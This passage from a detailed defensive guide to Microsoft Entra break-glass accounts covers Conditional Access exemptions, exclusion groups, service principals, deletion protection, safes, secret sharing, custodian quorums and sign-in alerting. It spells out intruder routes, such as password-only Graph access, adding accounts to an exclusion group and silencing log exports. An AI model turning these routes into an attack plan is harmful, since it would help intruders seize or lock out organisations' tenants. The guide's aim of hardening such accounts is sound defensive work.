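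This is a serious gap for an emergency account that is exempt from every Conditional Access rule. A thief with only the password should not be able to take over the company's Azure subscriptions the way Storm-0501 did, because granting access to a subscription changes a resource, which requires MFA. But the thief may be able to use a Global Administrator's powers over the directory, which include creating accounts and rewriting the Conditional Access rules. A company can check for this gap by having a tester sign in to a tool outside the listed services with only the password. It should repeat the test periodically, since Microsoft may extend the requirement.

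The easiest remedy is to change the password to a long random string that nobody writes down. An intruder then cannot find it in a file or persuade a custodian to reveal it. The custodians can no longer use the password as a fallback, and the company still has to control who can reset it.

### Exempt from every rule, or from all but one

Microsoft now advises exempting emergency accounts from every rule that could block them, reasoning that the passkey already protects them. It previously advised exempting at least one account.

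Truesec would exclude the accounts "unless specific policies for emergency accounts are in place". This exception allows a rule that applies only to the emergency accounts and requires a passkey for every application. The argument for such a rule is that registering a passkey does not stop anyone from signing in another way. If the account also has a password, a service that does not require MFA may accept the password alone.

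The two arrangements behave the same in most outages and differ mainly when somebody has a password but no key.

| Event | Exempt from every blocking rule | One rule that requires a passkey |
|---|---|---|
| The phone network, device service or federated provider fails | The passkey works | The passkey works |
| A colleague writes a faulty rule but remembers the exclusion | The passkey works | The passkey works |
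| Someone misconfigures the dedicated rule | Does not arise | Nobody can sign in |
| All the keys are lost, or the tenant's settings reject them | A known password may open Graph, but not the portals | Nobody can sign in |
| A thief has the password only | The thief may be able to change the directory through Graph | The thief cannot sign in |
| A thief has a key and its PIN | The thief has full access | The thief has full access |

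A password that still opens Graph might let an administrator repair the tenant if the company loses its keys, but it would also let a thief damage the tenant. The company therefore has to decide first whether to keep a usable password. If it keeps one, full exemption preserves that fallback, and the company must guard the password as carefully as the keys. If it discards the password, the choice between the two arrangements matters much less.

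A dedicated rule is still useful after the company has discarded the password, because an intruder who resets the password would also have to register a passkey, which leaves another trace. But an administrator may misconfigure the rule, for instance by editing the list of methods it accepts. Regular tests will eventually reveal the mistake, though an outage may happen before they do.

A company could also put one account under the dedicated rule and exempt the other completely. It could then still sign in if the rule broke, but an intruder could choose the less protected account. For most companies, the simplest sound arrangement is to exempt both accounts fully and discard their passwords. A company with more to lose could add the dedicated rule to both accounts, if it is willing to test them after every change to its sign-in settings.

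Microsoft also suggests preparing contingency rules, which administrators can switch on during an outage to restore access for the most important users. These rules can shorten an emergency, but an administrator must still be able to sign in to switch them on.

### How an exclusion group becomes a way in

Microsoft recommends putting the emergency accounts in a dedicated group and excluding that group from the rules. An administrator can then replace an account without editing every rule. But anyone who can add an account to the group can exempt that account from every rule that excludes the group. An intruder who does this doesn't change any rules, so an alert triggered only by rule changes won't fire.

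By default, many people can edit the membership of an ordinary security group, including its owners and the holders of several administrator roles much weaker than Global Administrator, such as User Administrator. Some applications can edit groups too. Suppose an intruder has stolen Ben's password but cannot get past the MFA rule. If the intruder has also taken over a User Administrator's account, they can use it to add Ben to the exclusion group. Ben's password alone is then enough to sign in to any service that relies on the company's own rules for MFA.

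Companies can reduce this risk by using a role-assignable group as the exclusion group. Entra protects this type more strictly because it can carry administrator roles, and only Global Administrators, Privileged Role Administrators and the group's owners can change its members. The group doesn't need to have a role assigned to it, but the company has to choose this type when creating it. The protection fails if an intruder steals an owner's account, takes over an application with permission to manage roles, or already holds one of the two administrator roles.

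Another protection is a restricted management administrative unit, a container for users and groups that most administrators cannot modify. An administrator needs a role assigned for that unit to change anything inside it, and a tenant-wide role is not enough. This keeps out help-desk staff and User Administrators, and the company can put the emergency accounts themselves in the unit to protect them from password resets. A Global Administrator cannot edit the contents directly either, but can remove an object from the unit or assign themselves a role over it. For an intruder with Global Administrator rights, the unit only adds a step that defenders might notice.

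Nobody can add or remove members of a role-assignable group while it is in a restricted unit, because only tenant-wide roles can edit such a group and the unit blocks those roles. To change the membership, somebody first has to take the group out of the unit. This suits a group whose two members hardly ever change, though it would be a nuisance for most others.

A company can also exempt the accounts without using a group. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Exclude Breakglass Accounts from Conditional Access Policies with PowerShell* (2023) calls a group overkill for so few accounts. It recommends excluding each account by name, using a script that finds rules lacking the exclusion and adds it. This removes the group as a target, but the script needs permission to rewrite Conditional Access rules, so an intruder who takes it over can do more damage than one who can edit a group. A script that only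 reports missing exclusions would be safer.

None of these measures stops an intruder who can edit the rules, because that intruder can exclude any account or switch the rules off. Companies therefore need alerts for changes to the rules as well as to the group. But an intruder may act before anyone responds to an alert, and one who controls the tenant may be able to stop the logs from reaching the people who watch them.

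If defenders find that someone has tampered with the exclusions, they may be able to restore an earlier version. Microsoft says Entra's backup service covers both groups and Conditional Access rules. The standard plan keeps daily backups for seven days, and a premium plan in preview keeps them for up to 30. Neither would have been long enough when intruders broke into Microsoft's own test tenant, because the company took six or seven weeks to detect them. A printed list of the group's members, kept with the emergency procedure, is a useful supplement because it is still available after the backups expire.

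An intruder can also delete the exclusion group to lock the company out. The emergency accounts then become subject to every rule that exempted them through that group. According to Microsoft, Entra now keeps deleted cloud security groups and their membership for 30 days. But an administrator must be able to sign in to restore one.

### A service principal as a second route

Some administrators have proposed giving the Global Administrator role to an application's service principal as a different kind of backup. Conditional Access rules for users do not apply to service principals, so even a rule that blocks every human account would not block it. The company would protect the service principal with a certificate whose private key never leaves a hardware device.

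A Microsoft employee, writing in a personal capacity, polled practitioners about the idea on LinkedIn and X and reported the results in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*. Of 817 votes, 165 (20.2%) were "yes", 327 (40.0%) "no" and 325 (39.8%) "maybe". The post counts "no" and "maybe" together to conclude that nearly 80% were opposed or sceptical, but it would be equally valid to count "yes" and "maybe" together and conclude that 60% did not reject the idea. The voters were also self-selected, so the poll is evidence that practitioners disagree but can't measure how opinion divides across the profession.

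Two supporters had used an application's permissions to get back into tenants where everyone had been locked out. One of them also said that companies managing hundreds of customers' tenants would struggle to handle hardware keys for all of them. Recovery through Microsoft support can be slow because Microsoft must make sure it is not handing the tenant to an impostor. Recovery may be impossible for a free or developer tenant, which has no contract or payment card to prove who owns it. The poll's author leaned towards "yes" for tenants like these and "maybe" for large customers with a dedicated Microsoft team.

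The opponents' most serious objection was that holders of two other roles, Application Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator, can manage the credentials of service principals. An intruder who took over an account with either role could add a credential to the emergency service principal and sign in as a Global Administrator, without needing the certificate in the safe. Companies often guard these two roles less closely than Global Administrator.

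Other protections are also weaker for service principals. A service principal never faces an MFA prompt, and a company cannot put one in a restricted management administrative unit. Conditional Access rules for service principals exist, but they require a separate licence and do not cover applications that belong to another organisation's tenant. An intruder can do a lot with a powerful application that nobody is watching. Midnight Blizzard, for example, used an old test application to reach Microsoft executives' email.

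For a company that already has two tested emergency accounts and a support contract, the service principal seems to create more risk than it removes. Its main advantage is that it works when a faulty rule blocks every user, but emergency accounts that are correctly excluded from the rules would work then too. One participant in the discussion suggested that Microsoft build a dedicated recovery account that requires several hardware keys and is automatically exempt from the rules. That would remove the need for most of these workarounds.

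### If an intruder deletes the accounts

An intruder who has become a Global Administrator can delete the emergency accounts to slow the company's response. Entra's protection for the last Global Administrator does not prevent this, because the intruder's own account counts as one.

Entra normally deletes an account in two stages. A "soft" deletion disables the account but leaves it restorable for 30 days. A "hard" deletion removes it permanently, and an intruder can do this without waiting 30 days. The company can then create a replacement, but someone has to register new keys and repeat the exclusions. The replacement will also have a new identifier, so alerts tied to the old one won't cover it.

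One partial defence is to make permanent deletion a "protected action", so that Conditional Access imposes an extra requirement, such as a passkey, when someone attempts it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Protected Actions to Stop Attackers Hard-Deleting Entra ID Accounts* (2025) suggests that this might stop some attackers. The requirement will not stop an attacker who can meet it or edit the rule that imposes it.

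In November 2026 Microsoft added a stronger defence, Hard Deletion Protection, which is still in preview. Once an administrator switches it on for an account, nobody can permanently delete that account for seven days after a soft deletion. The block applies even to Global Administrators, according to Spcnet.it's *Entra ID Hard Deletion Protection* (2026). Restoring the account keeps the protection on, and another soft deletion starts a new seven-day period (Pogorelec, *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion*, 2026).

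Nobody can switch the protection off once it is on, so an intruder cannot remove it before deleting the account. This is inconvenient for ordinary staff accounts, which companies may need to delete promptly, but it hardly matters for an emergency account. KBY Technologies' *Entra Hard Deletion Protection* lists emergency accounts among the first things to protect, along with groups that grant privileged access. Exclusion groups should be protected too. The feature does not support accounts synchronised from an on-premises directory, which is another reason to create emergency accounts in the cloud.

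The protection works only if an administrator switches it on before an object is deleted, according to *Hard Deletion Protection for Entra ID Directory Objects* (Redmond, 2026). Redmond also criticises the feature's audit records, which show that somebody updated an object but, as KBY Technologies notes, do not make clear what changed.

Hard Deletion Protection does not prevent soft deletion, and a soft-deleted emergency account cannot sign in. If the intruder deletes both emergency accounts and disables every other administrator, nobody at the company can recover the accounts without Microsoft's help. The intruder can delete the accounts permanently after seven days, and Microsoft's help may take longer than that. An intruder can also make the accounts useless without deleting them by removing their role or their passkeys, which the protection does not prevent.

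## Storing the credential so that it is safe and still reachable

An emergency account is only useful if someone can get its credential quickly, perhaps at night and with the office network down. But an intruder may have months to look for it. Keeping copies in more places makes the credential easier to get for custodians and intruders alike, while splitting it among several people makes it harder for both.

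The usual credential for an Entra emergency account is now a passkey on a hardware key. Microsoft points out that most organisations also need emergency access to on-premises systems and outside applications, and many of those still accept a password. The hardware key's PIN and the safe's combination are also secrets that someone has to store.

### What a thief needs and what an outage blocks

| How the company stores the credential | What an intruder needs | What puts it out of reach |
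|---|---|---|
| Password in a sealed envelope in a safe | A minute alone with the open envelope | A jammed lock, a lost combination, a fire, a closed building |
| Hardware key in a safe, PIN kept elsewhere | Both the key and the PIN | The same events, a faulty key or a forgotten PIN |
| Certificate on a smart card | The card and its PIN, or control of the system that issues certificates | An expired certificate, or a failure in the systems that issue and check it |
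| Password vault | An account that can read the entry, or a flaw in the vault's software | An outage of the vault, its network or the sign-in system in front of it |
| Secret split among n custodians, any k of whom can rebuild it | Any k shares, or the computer on which the custodians rejoin them | More than n − k custodians away at once |

A written password is the easiest of these to steal unnoticed, because a thief can photograph it and put it back. According to Yubico's *Simplifying break glass account security with YubiKeys*, a passkey's private key never leaves the hardware key, so a thief normally has to take the hardware key itself. Yubico makes such keys, but the claim holds for the standard in general. In 2024, however, researchers showed that someone who had certain YubiKeys in hand and laboratory equipment could copy the private key. A state intruder who could borrow a key from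 a safe for a day might be able to do this.

*Emergency Accounts*, a guide by the European security company NVISO, recommends registering keys from different makers so that a flaw in one model does not affect them all. The company registering the keys should also check that the makers don't use the same chip, because the 2024 flaw was in software from a chip manufacturer that also supplied other products.

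Even a short PIN gives good protection, because a FIDO2 key stops accepting PINs after eight wrong attempts in a row. The key then needs a reset, which erases the passkey. A custodian who misremembers the PIN can therefore destroy the credential during an emergency, so the company needs a written copy of the PIN, stored well away from the key.

To prevent one person from using a key alone, NVISO suggests either giving two people half of the safe's combination each, or giving one person the combination and another the key's PIN. NVISO also accepts a fingerprint in place of the PIN, but a custodian cannot pass a fingerprint on to a successor or read it out over the phone. A hardware key has no battery, but somebody has to keep phones and laptops charged and updated, so NVISO advises against using them as emergency credentials.

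A certificate can be just as hard to copy as a passkey if its private key stays on a smart card. But an intruder who controls the system that issues certificates may be able to create a valid one for the emergency account without needing the card in the safe.

### Password vaults

A password vault is software that encrypts secrets and releases them to people or programs after checking who they are. Vaults suit everyday administrator passwords because they record who read each one and can change it afterwards, but they are less suitable for emergency credentials. If administrators sign in to the vault through Entra, a lockout from Entra also locks them out of the vault. Yubico lists vault failure among the emergencies that break-glass accounts are for.

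A vault also concentrates credentials in a single target. In August 2025 Cyata, an Israeli security startup, published nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur, both widely used products. An intruder with no credentials could combine some of the Conjur flaws to take over the vault. Conjur could check a caller's Amazon identity with Amazon, but an intruder could redirect the check to their own server and pose as anyone, according to Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025).

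Only six of the 14 flaws that Cyata called "high-severity" score 7 or more out of 10 on its own list, the usual threshold for that label. The worst flaw in HashiCorp's product, present for most of the product's ten-year history, let an intruder run code on the vault's server, but HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) says that exploiting it required an operator who already had high privileges in the vault. The Conjur flaws were more dangerous for a company whose vault an intruder could reach over the network.

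Both vendors released fixes before Cyata published the details. CyberArk had announced its five flaws on 15 July, in a notice quoted in *Five new CVEs published for Cyberark Conjur OSS* (Solar Designer, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that CyberArk knew of no attacks that used them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an intruder who controls a vault may also control its logs.

Cyata also found that HashiCorp's vault needs one file to decrypt its contents. An intruder who deletes that file permanently locks out everyone, including administrators. A company that keeps its only copy of an emergency credential in a vault could therefore lose it in the same attack that caused the emergency.

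A vault can still hold half of a credential. If the PIN is in the vault and the hardware key is in a safe, an intruder who breaks into the vault gets nothing usable. The company also needs a paper copy of the PIN at another site, in case the vault fails.

### Sealing, inspecting and re-sealing

Many safes keep no record of who has opened them. A tamper-evident bag can show that someone has reached the credential, though not who. The bag is opaque, has a unique number, and closes with an adhesive that leaves a visible mark if someone peels it back. Two people put the credential in the bag, sign across the seal and photograph both sides. They write the bag's number in a log, which they keep outside the safe so that a thief who opens the safe cannot alter both the bag and the log.

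A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the bag, so it is useful only if someone inspects it. Inspectors should compare the bag's number with the log and the bag with its photograph. They should check every edge, because a thief may cut a seam and reglue it instead of touching the flap. They can use an unused bag of the same type for comparison, but the company should lock up its spare bags too. An identical-looking hardware key in an intact bag would pass a visual check, so the log should also record the key's serial number.

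Seals work best against a curious colleague or a thief in a hurry. Intelligence services have long experience of opening sealed packages without leaving traces, so a company worried about them should treat an intact seal as weak evidence that nobody has opened the package. A hardware key adds more protection than a better sealed bag, because the key is hard to copy even for someone who opens the safe undetected.

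If a seal is broken and the log does not explain why, the company should assume that someone has stolen the credential. For a hardware key, that means removing its passkey from the account and registering a new key with a new PIN, rather than resealing the old key in a new bag.

Custodians also have to change the PIN or password after every legitimate use, because whoever used it may remember it. They then seal the credential in a new bag and log the date, the reason, the new bag's number and the names of everyone present. The test that Microsoft recommends at least every 90 days also breaks the seal, so a log with fewer than four entries a year suggests that someone has skipped tests. Microsoft also recommends changing the safe's combination regularly and whenever someone who knows it leaves the company.

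NVISO recommends that all the custodians be present when the company first registers the keys. They can watch the registration, enter the PINs themselves and test the account before anyone closes the safe. This makes it harder for the administrator who registers the keys to add an extra one and keep it.

### Safes that would not open

Microsoft recommends keeping the credential in fireproof safes in separate locations. However, a fireproof safe may be easy to break into, and one that protects paper may still get hot enough inside to ruin electronics. Makers of burglary-resistant safes typically rate them by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools. Such a safe only delays a thief, so it has to be somewhere an alarm or a guard will bring help within that time.

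Legitimate users can have trouble with safes as well. On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. The employees looked it up in an internal password manager that Google had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators, and the traffic took it offline. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the recovery.

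The service had run for five years without failing, and the engineer on call did not know that restarting it required a smart card. Google kept these cards in safes in several offices. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was in the password manager. Another, in California, had memorised the combination of a different safe and got a card out, but the service still would not start. The Australian team then spent an hour drilling its safe open, and its cards produced the same error. The engineers needed another hour to work out that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

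Storing the combination in the system that the safe's contents were meant to restore is a circular dependency, like those that lock administrators out of Entra. A company can look for others by listing everything a custodian would need during an outage, such as the combination, the door badge, the card reader and colleagues' phone numbers, and checking which would still work. Having several safes helped Google, even though the drilling proved unnecessary, because a second set of cards produced the same error. A Hacker News commenter observed that this was a clue that the cards weren't at fault.

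Google also uses safes to back up the master key of its main system for managing encryption keys. Hundreds of machines hold the key in memory, and a few safes hold backups on hardware devices (Kanagala, Möller and colleagues, 2018, *High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)*). Google should need the safes only if all those machines lose the key at once.

In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ICANN holds the root key of DNSSEC, a system that lets computers check that the internet addresses they look up are authentic. Staff and outside volunteers hold the ceremony about every three months to use the key. The key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that performs cryptographic operations without revealing its keys. The participants activate the module with smart cards. Afterwards they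 separate and seal the parts and return them to the safes, according to Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020).

On 11 February, the day before the ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo, California, found a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. Davies announced the delay that night (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). Repairs began on Friday the 14th, and on Saturday Davies reported that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). ICANN rescheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, just over three days late.

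The delay did no harm. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that DNSSEC would continue without interruption, and ICANN had a complete replica facility in Virginia. ICANN could also wait because it uses its key on a schedule and found the fault before anyone urgently needed the safe. Administrators who have lost control of a tenant can't wait three days for a locksmith, so they need a second safe they can reach in hours.

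### Splitting a secret among custodians

Cutting a long password into pieces, as organisations used to do, is a crude way to share it among custodians. If three people each hold eight characters of a 24-character password, losing any piece makes the password unusable, and any two holders together need to guess only eight characters.

Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It lets any k of n custodians rebuild a secret, while any k − 1 of them together learn nothing about it.

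Suppose the secret is the number 6, and any two of Ana, Ben and Chloe should be able to recover it. A trusted computer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4. It calculates 6 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 10, 14 and 18, and divides each result by 11. The remainders are the shares: 10 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 7 for Chloe.

The shares are points on a line, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. From their two shares, Ben and Chloe can work out that the line rises by 7 − 3 = 4 at each step. Going back two steps from Ben's share gives 3 − 8 = −5, and adding 11 gives 6, the secret. Ana alone cannot rule out any possible secret. Her share of 10 fits a secret of 6 with a random number of 4, but it also fits a secret of 0 with a random number of 10, and each of the eleven possible secrets has one random number that would produce her share.

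To require three custodians, the computer uses the curve 6 + ax + bx², where a and b are random numbers, because three points are needed to determine it. Real systems replace 11 with a much larger prime so that the secret can be as long as a cryptographic key.

Shamir's method protects the secret only while it is split into shares. When custodians combine the shares, the whole secret appears on one computer. An intruder on that computer, or a custodian watching the screen, can copy the secret and use it later without the shares. The computer that created the shares poses the same risk. The company therefore has to change the secret and create new shares after each use.

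A hardware security module can enforce a quorum without reassembling the key. The module generates the key internally, and the custodians' smart cards only authorise the module to use it. Nobody takes the key away after an operation, so the custodians have to return for the next one.

Such modules can break, though, so companies make backups, which also need protection. Keyfactor's *smart card handling* describes a product in which the module uses a backup key to encrypt any data that leaves it, and writes that key to a set of smart cards. A thief who collects enough of these cards and a copy of the encrypted data may be able to restore the keys on another module. The backup cards therefore need custodians as careful as those who hold the cards that authorise everyday use.

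A company can also spread the trust over several modules. *SafetyPin*, a research design for encrypted backups, encrypts each backup so that most of a small cluster of modules must take part in decrypting it. The size of the cluster depends on what fraction of the modules an attacker might compromise and what fraction might fail. A company faces the same trade-off with human custodians.

Entra has no direct way to require a quorum for signing in to an emergency account, because any one registered passkey, with its PIN, is enough. The company has to create the quorum physically, by keeping the security key, its PIN and the safe's combination separate. It can also use Shamir's secret sharing to split the PIN or the combination among custodians, provided that they change it after reassembling it.

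### How many custodians

Suppose each custodian is unavailable 10% of the time, and an intruder has a 2% chance of compromising each one during the life of the credential, by theft, deception, bribery or threats. These numbers are invented. Suppose also, for now, that one custodian being unavailable or compromised doesn't change the odds for the others.

Under an "any 2 of 3" rule, the company is locked out when at least two custodians are unavailable. If each custodian independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that exactly two are unavailable is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. Adding the 0.1% chance that all three are unavailable gives 2.8%. If the intruder independently has a 2% chance of compromising each custodian, the same calculation gives about a 0.12% chance of compromising at least two.

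| Who must act | Locked out | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 2% |
| Any 1 of 2 | 1% | 3.96% |
| Both of 2 | 19% | 0.04% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |

Giving a second person full access cuts lockouts to a tenth but nearly doubles the chance of theft. Requiring both people to act makes theft less likely but lockouts more likely. With three custodians, any two of whom can act, both are less likely than with one custodian, and with five they are less likely still.

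NVISO's arrangements for a single safe amount to "both of 2", with a 19% chance of a lockout. NVISO also advises repeating the setup in another region. With a second safe and two different people, the company is locked out only if both sites fail, and the chance of that is 3.6%. The intruder now has two pairs to target but must compromise both members of the same pair, which has a 0.08% chance of happening. A company that cannot set up a cryptographic quorum can therefore get close to "any 2 of 3" with two ordinary safes and four reliable people.

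Because each site has a known location, NVISO also suggests a Conditional Access rule that limits where the emergency accounts can sign in from. This would hinder a thief who had left the building with the key and the PIN. But it would also lock out the custodians if the sites' internet connections failed or their IP addresses changed, so it removes some of the reachability that the second safe provided.

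### When custodians fail together

An intruder will look for a way to compromise all the custodians at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises them all, and the other risks stay the same. The chance of compromise under "any 2 of 3" then rises from 0.12% to 1.12%. Under "any 3 of 5" it rises from 0.008% to 1.01%, about 130 times as high.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared event. Going from three custodians to five made theft 15 times less likely when the risks were independent, but with the shared event included, it reduces the likelihood by only about a tenth. Halving the chance of the shared event from 1% to 0.5% would help much more. Three custodians would then be compromised 0.62% of the time, less often than five custodians with a 1% chance of the shared event.

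Such an event could happen if the custodians all use the same computer to sign in, or if their keys contain the same faulty chip. It could also happen if they report to one manager who can order them to cooperate, or live in the same country, where the government may be able to compel them all. A company can reduce these risks by choosing custodians from different teams and, where possible, different countries.

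Custodians can also become unavailable together. ICANN's next ceremony was due on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel. Four of the outside volunteers sent the keys to their safe deposit boxes to ICANN's staff, who acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that ICANN had also considered drilling the boxes open. ICANN planned to produce enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when the volunteers could next meet.

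This kept DNSSEC running, but people who worked for the same organisation now held keys that ICANN had deliberately given to outsiders. An organisation under pressure may combine its custodians' roles in the same way, and an intruder could try to create that pressure. The company should decide in advance who may stand in for whom. Otherwise, a custodian who gets an urgent request to send a key to the office may not be able to tell whether it came from a colleague or an impostor.

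The theft from Bybit in February 2025 shows how a quorum can fail even when every custodian is honest and every key is safe. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange. Several people, each with their own private key, had to approve any transfer from the wallet that held it. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet's software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction the approvers signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

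The approvers were separate people, but they all relied on the same web page, so deceiving all of them was no harder than deceiving one. Their signing devices did not display the transaction clearly enough to make the deception obvious. An approver can avoid this by checking the request on a device that runs different software, and by refusing to sign anything that the device cannot display clearly. The same precautions apply wherever two people must authorise access to model weights.

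For an emergency account, a compromised workstation is the equivalent of the altered web page. A passkey cannot protect the session after sign-in if an intruder controls the computer, and two custodians sitting at that computer would see only what the intruder lets it display. One of them could instead use the other emergency account on a separate computer to check what has changed in the tenant. This exposes a second powerful account to a second machine, so it makes sense only if the company reserves both machines for emergency access and nobody uses either for email or browsing.

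## Raising an alarm when the account is used

A credential can be stolen however it is stored, so a company also needs to find out quickly when someone uses an emergency account. This is easier than most security monitoring because legitimate use should be rare.

Security teams usually have to pick out attacks from a mass of harmless alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts about AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. An emergency account has no everyday use, so it doesn't create this noise. A company that tests two accounts every quarter expects eight sign-ins a year, all on dates it chose. Any other sign-in means an emergency, a mistake or an intruder, and the company needs to know which. Microsoft says monitoring of these accounts "should discover no account activity" and recommends a high-priority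 alert whenever someone uses or changes one.

The alert therefore doesn't have to judge whether a sign-in looks unusual. It is harder to make sure the record of the sign-in reaches someone who can act on it, even when other systems are failing.

### From the sign-in to the responder

According to Microsoft, when someone signs in, Entra queues and processes the details of the event before passing the record to other services, such as Azure Monitor, which stores and searches logs. The company using Entra has to switch on this export and choose which kinds of record to include. A new export can take up to three days to deliver its first records, so the company should set it up well before it relies on the accounts.

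In Azure Monitor, a scheduled query searches the stored records every few minutes. If it finds a match, it sends notifications, such as emails, text messages and phone calls. Someone then has to notice them, work out what has happened and respond.

*Create Emergency Access Accounts for Azure AD* (Hildebrand, 2022) describes an alert of this kind that runs every five minutes and sends an email and a text message. Hildebrand, a Microsoft engineer, made a separate rule for each account and put the account's name in the rule's name, which appears in the text message. A responder woken at night can then tell which account to investigate without signing in.

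### What Microsoft's sample rule misses

Microsoft publishes a sample alert rule for emergency accounts. It searches the sign-in log for the accounts' object identifiers, the fixed codes that Entra gives them, and raises an alert of the highest severity if it finds a match.

An alert rule that matches an account's object identifier still works if someone renames the account, but it needs updating for each replacement account. *Zero Trust in Azure Identity* (2021) instead suggests matching names that begin with "BG". This automatically covers new accounts with that prefix, but an intruder could evade it by renaming the account.

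The sample rule also picks up failed sign-ins. Hildebrand considers this important because anyone who tries to sign in must know the account's name. If the name is obvious, though, a mass password-guessing campaign might trigger the alert repeatedly.

The rule's main weakness is that it reads only one table, SigninLogs, which covers interactive sign-ins, where a person enters a password or passes an MFA check. Entra exports other activity to separate tables, whose names and contents Microsoft and Microsoft document:

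| Table | What it records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| SigninLogs | A person signing in | Someone using the emergency account directly |
| AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs | An application signing in on a user's behalf | Someone reusing a custodian's session |
| AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs | An application signing in as itself | An intruder returning through an application |
| AADManagedIdentitySignInLogs | An Azure resource signing in with credentials that Azure manages | An intruder returning through a server in Azure |
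| AuditLogs | Changes to users, groups and applications | A password reset, a new passkey or a new role |
| MicrosoftGraphActivityLogs | Requests to Microsoft Graph | What the account read, as well as what it changed |

The second table matters because, after a sign-in, Entra issues tokens that let applications keep working without asking the user to authenticate again. An intruder who copies a token from a custodian's workstation during a test may be able to use it from another computer without a new interactive sign-in. KQL Search's *Multiple Activity With Entra ID Break Glass Account*, a query shared by the security community, searches the first two tables and groups the records by network address, which makes it easier to notice that someone is using the account from a second place.

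Adding the two application tables to the same query would achieve little, because their records contain an application's identifier, not the emergency account's. The company cannot list the identifier of an application that an intruder has yet to create. It should instead trigger an alert when the audit log shows that anyone has given an application a new credential or a powerful permission. A company that keeps a service principal as a backup knows its identifier and can watch for it directly.

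A company can check its coverage during a test by signing in through both a browser and the command-line tool, then finding which table holds the record of each sign-in.

### Events other than sign-ins

An intruder who resets an emergency account's password or adds a passkey to it leaves a record, so an alert for either change may give defenders time to act before the intruder signs in. Other changes can reveal an intruder who is trying to lock out the custodians or avoid detection.

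| Event | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Failed sign-in | Someone knows or has guessed the account's name |
| Sign-in that stops at the MFA check | Someone has the password |
| Password reset | Someone is preparing to use the account |
| New passkey or Temporary Access Pass | Someone can sign in without the key in the safe |
| Removal of a passkey or role, or deletion of the account | Someone is trying to lock the custodians out |
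| New Global Administrator | An intruder has created another way in |
| Change to the exclusion group or an access rule | An intruder has exempted another account, or the emergency accounts have lost their exemption |
| Global Administrator taking control of Azure subscriptions | An intruder is about to reach the company's servers and storage |
| Change to the alert rule, its recipients or the log export | Someone wants to act without setting off the alarm |

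An administrator can issue a Temporary Access Pass, a short-lived code that lets a user sign in and register a new passkey. Anyone who holds a pass for an emergency account can use it to sign in to that account and register their own passkey.

If the company has discarded the account's password, a sign-in that stops at the MFA check probably means that someone has reset the password, because nobody should know the old one.

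Most of these events appear in Entra's audit log. Azure's separate activity log records when a Global Administrator takes control of subscriptions or someone edits an alert rule. An alert rule that searches only the Entra tables will miss those events.

### A budget of 25 minutes

A company can estimate how long an intruder would have before anyone responded by adding up the delays.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
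|---|---|---|
| The record reaches the log store | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The next scheduled query finds it | Up to 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A responder receives the alert, checks it and acts | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |

The first figure is realistic but not guaranteed. Microsoft says that log data takes 20 seconds to 3 minutes on average to become available in Azure Monitor, but that the indexing stage takes about 5 minutes when there is little data, and that records in Azure's activity log take 3 to 20 minutes. Failures can add much more. On Microsoft's forum, gone2 (2023), in *How long does/should a Sign-In Log take to show in Sign-In Logs?*, described waiting half an hour for a failed sign-in to appear in Entra's own log. A volunteer moderator replied that it usually took no more than 15 minutes. A half-hour delay would raise the total from 25 minutes to 50.

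The time people take can vary much more than that. In September 2026 intruders using AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit whose volunteers report security flaws. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the damage. Its volunteers had to assemble in person. Detection may have taken longer than 19 minutes, because Columbus dates the break-in to 21 September, whereas Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, says that the institute noticed suspicious activity on the 24th.

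A company that wants to respond within 15 minutes needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to act. Running the query every minute instead of every five would save only about two minutes on average. A sensor on the safe's door could save more, because it would raise an alarm before the thief reached a computer. The sensor would not detect an intruder who took over the account remotely, so the company also needs alerts for password resets and new passkeys.

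### What an intruder can do in that time

Security companies often measure an intruder's speed by "breakout time", the time the intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. One of them, CrowdStrike (2026), put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

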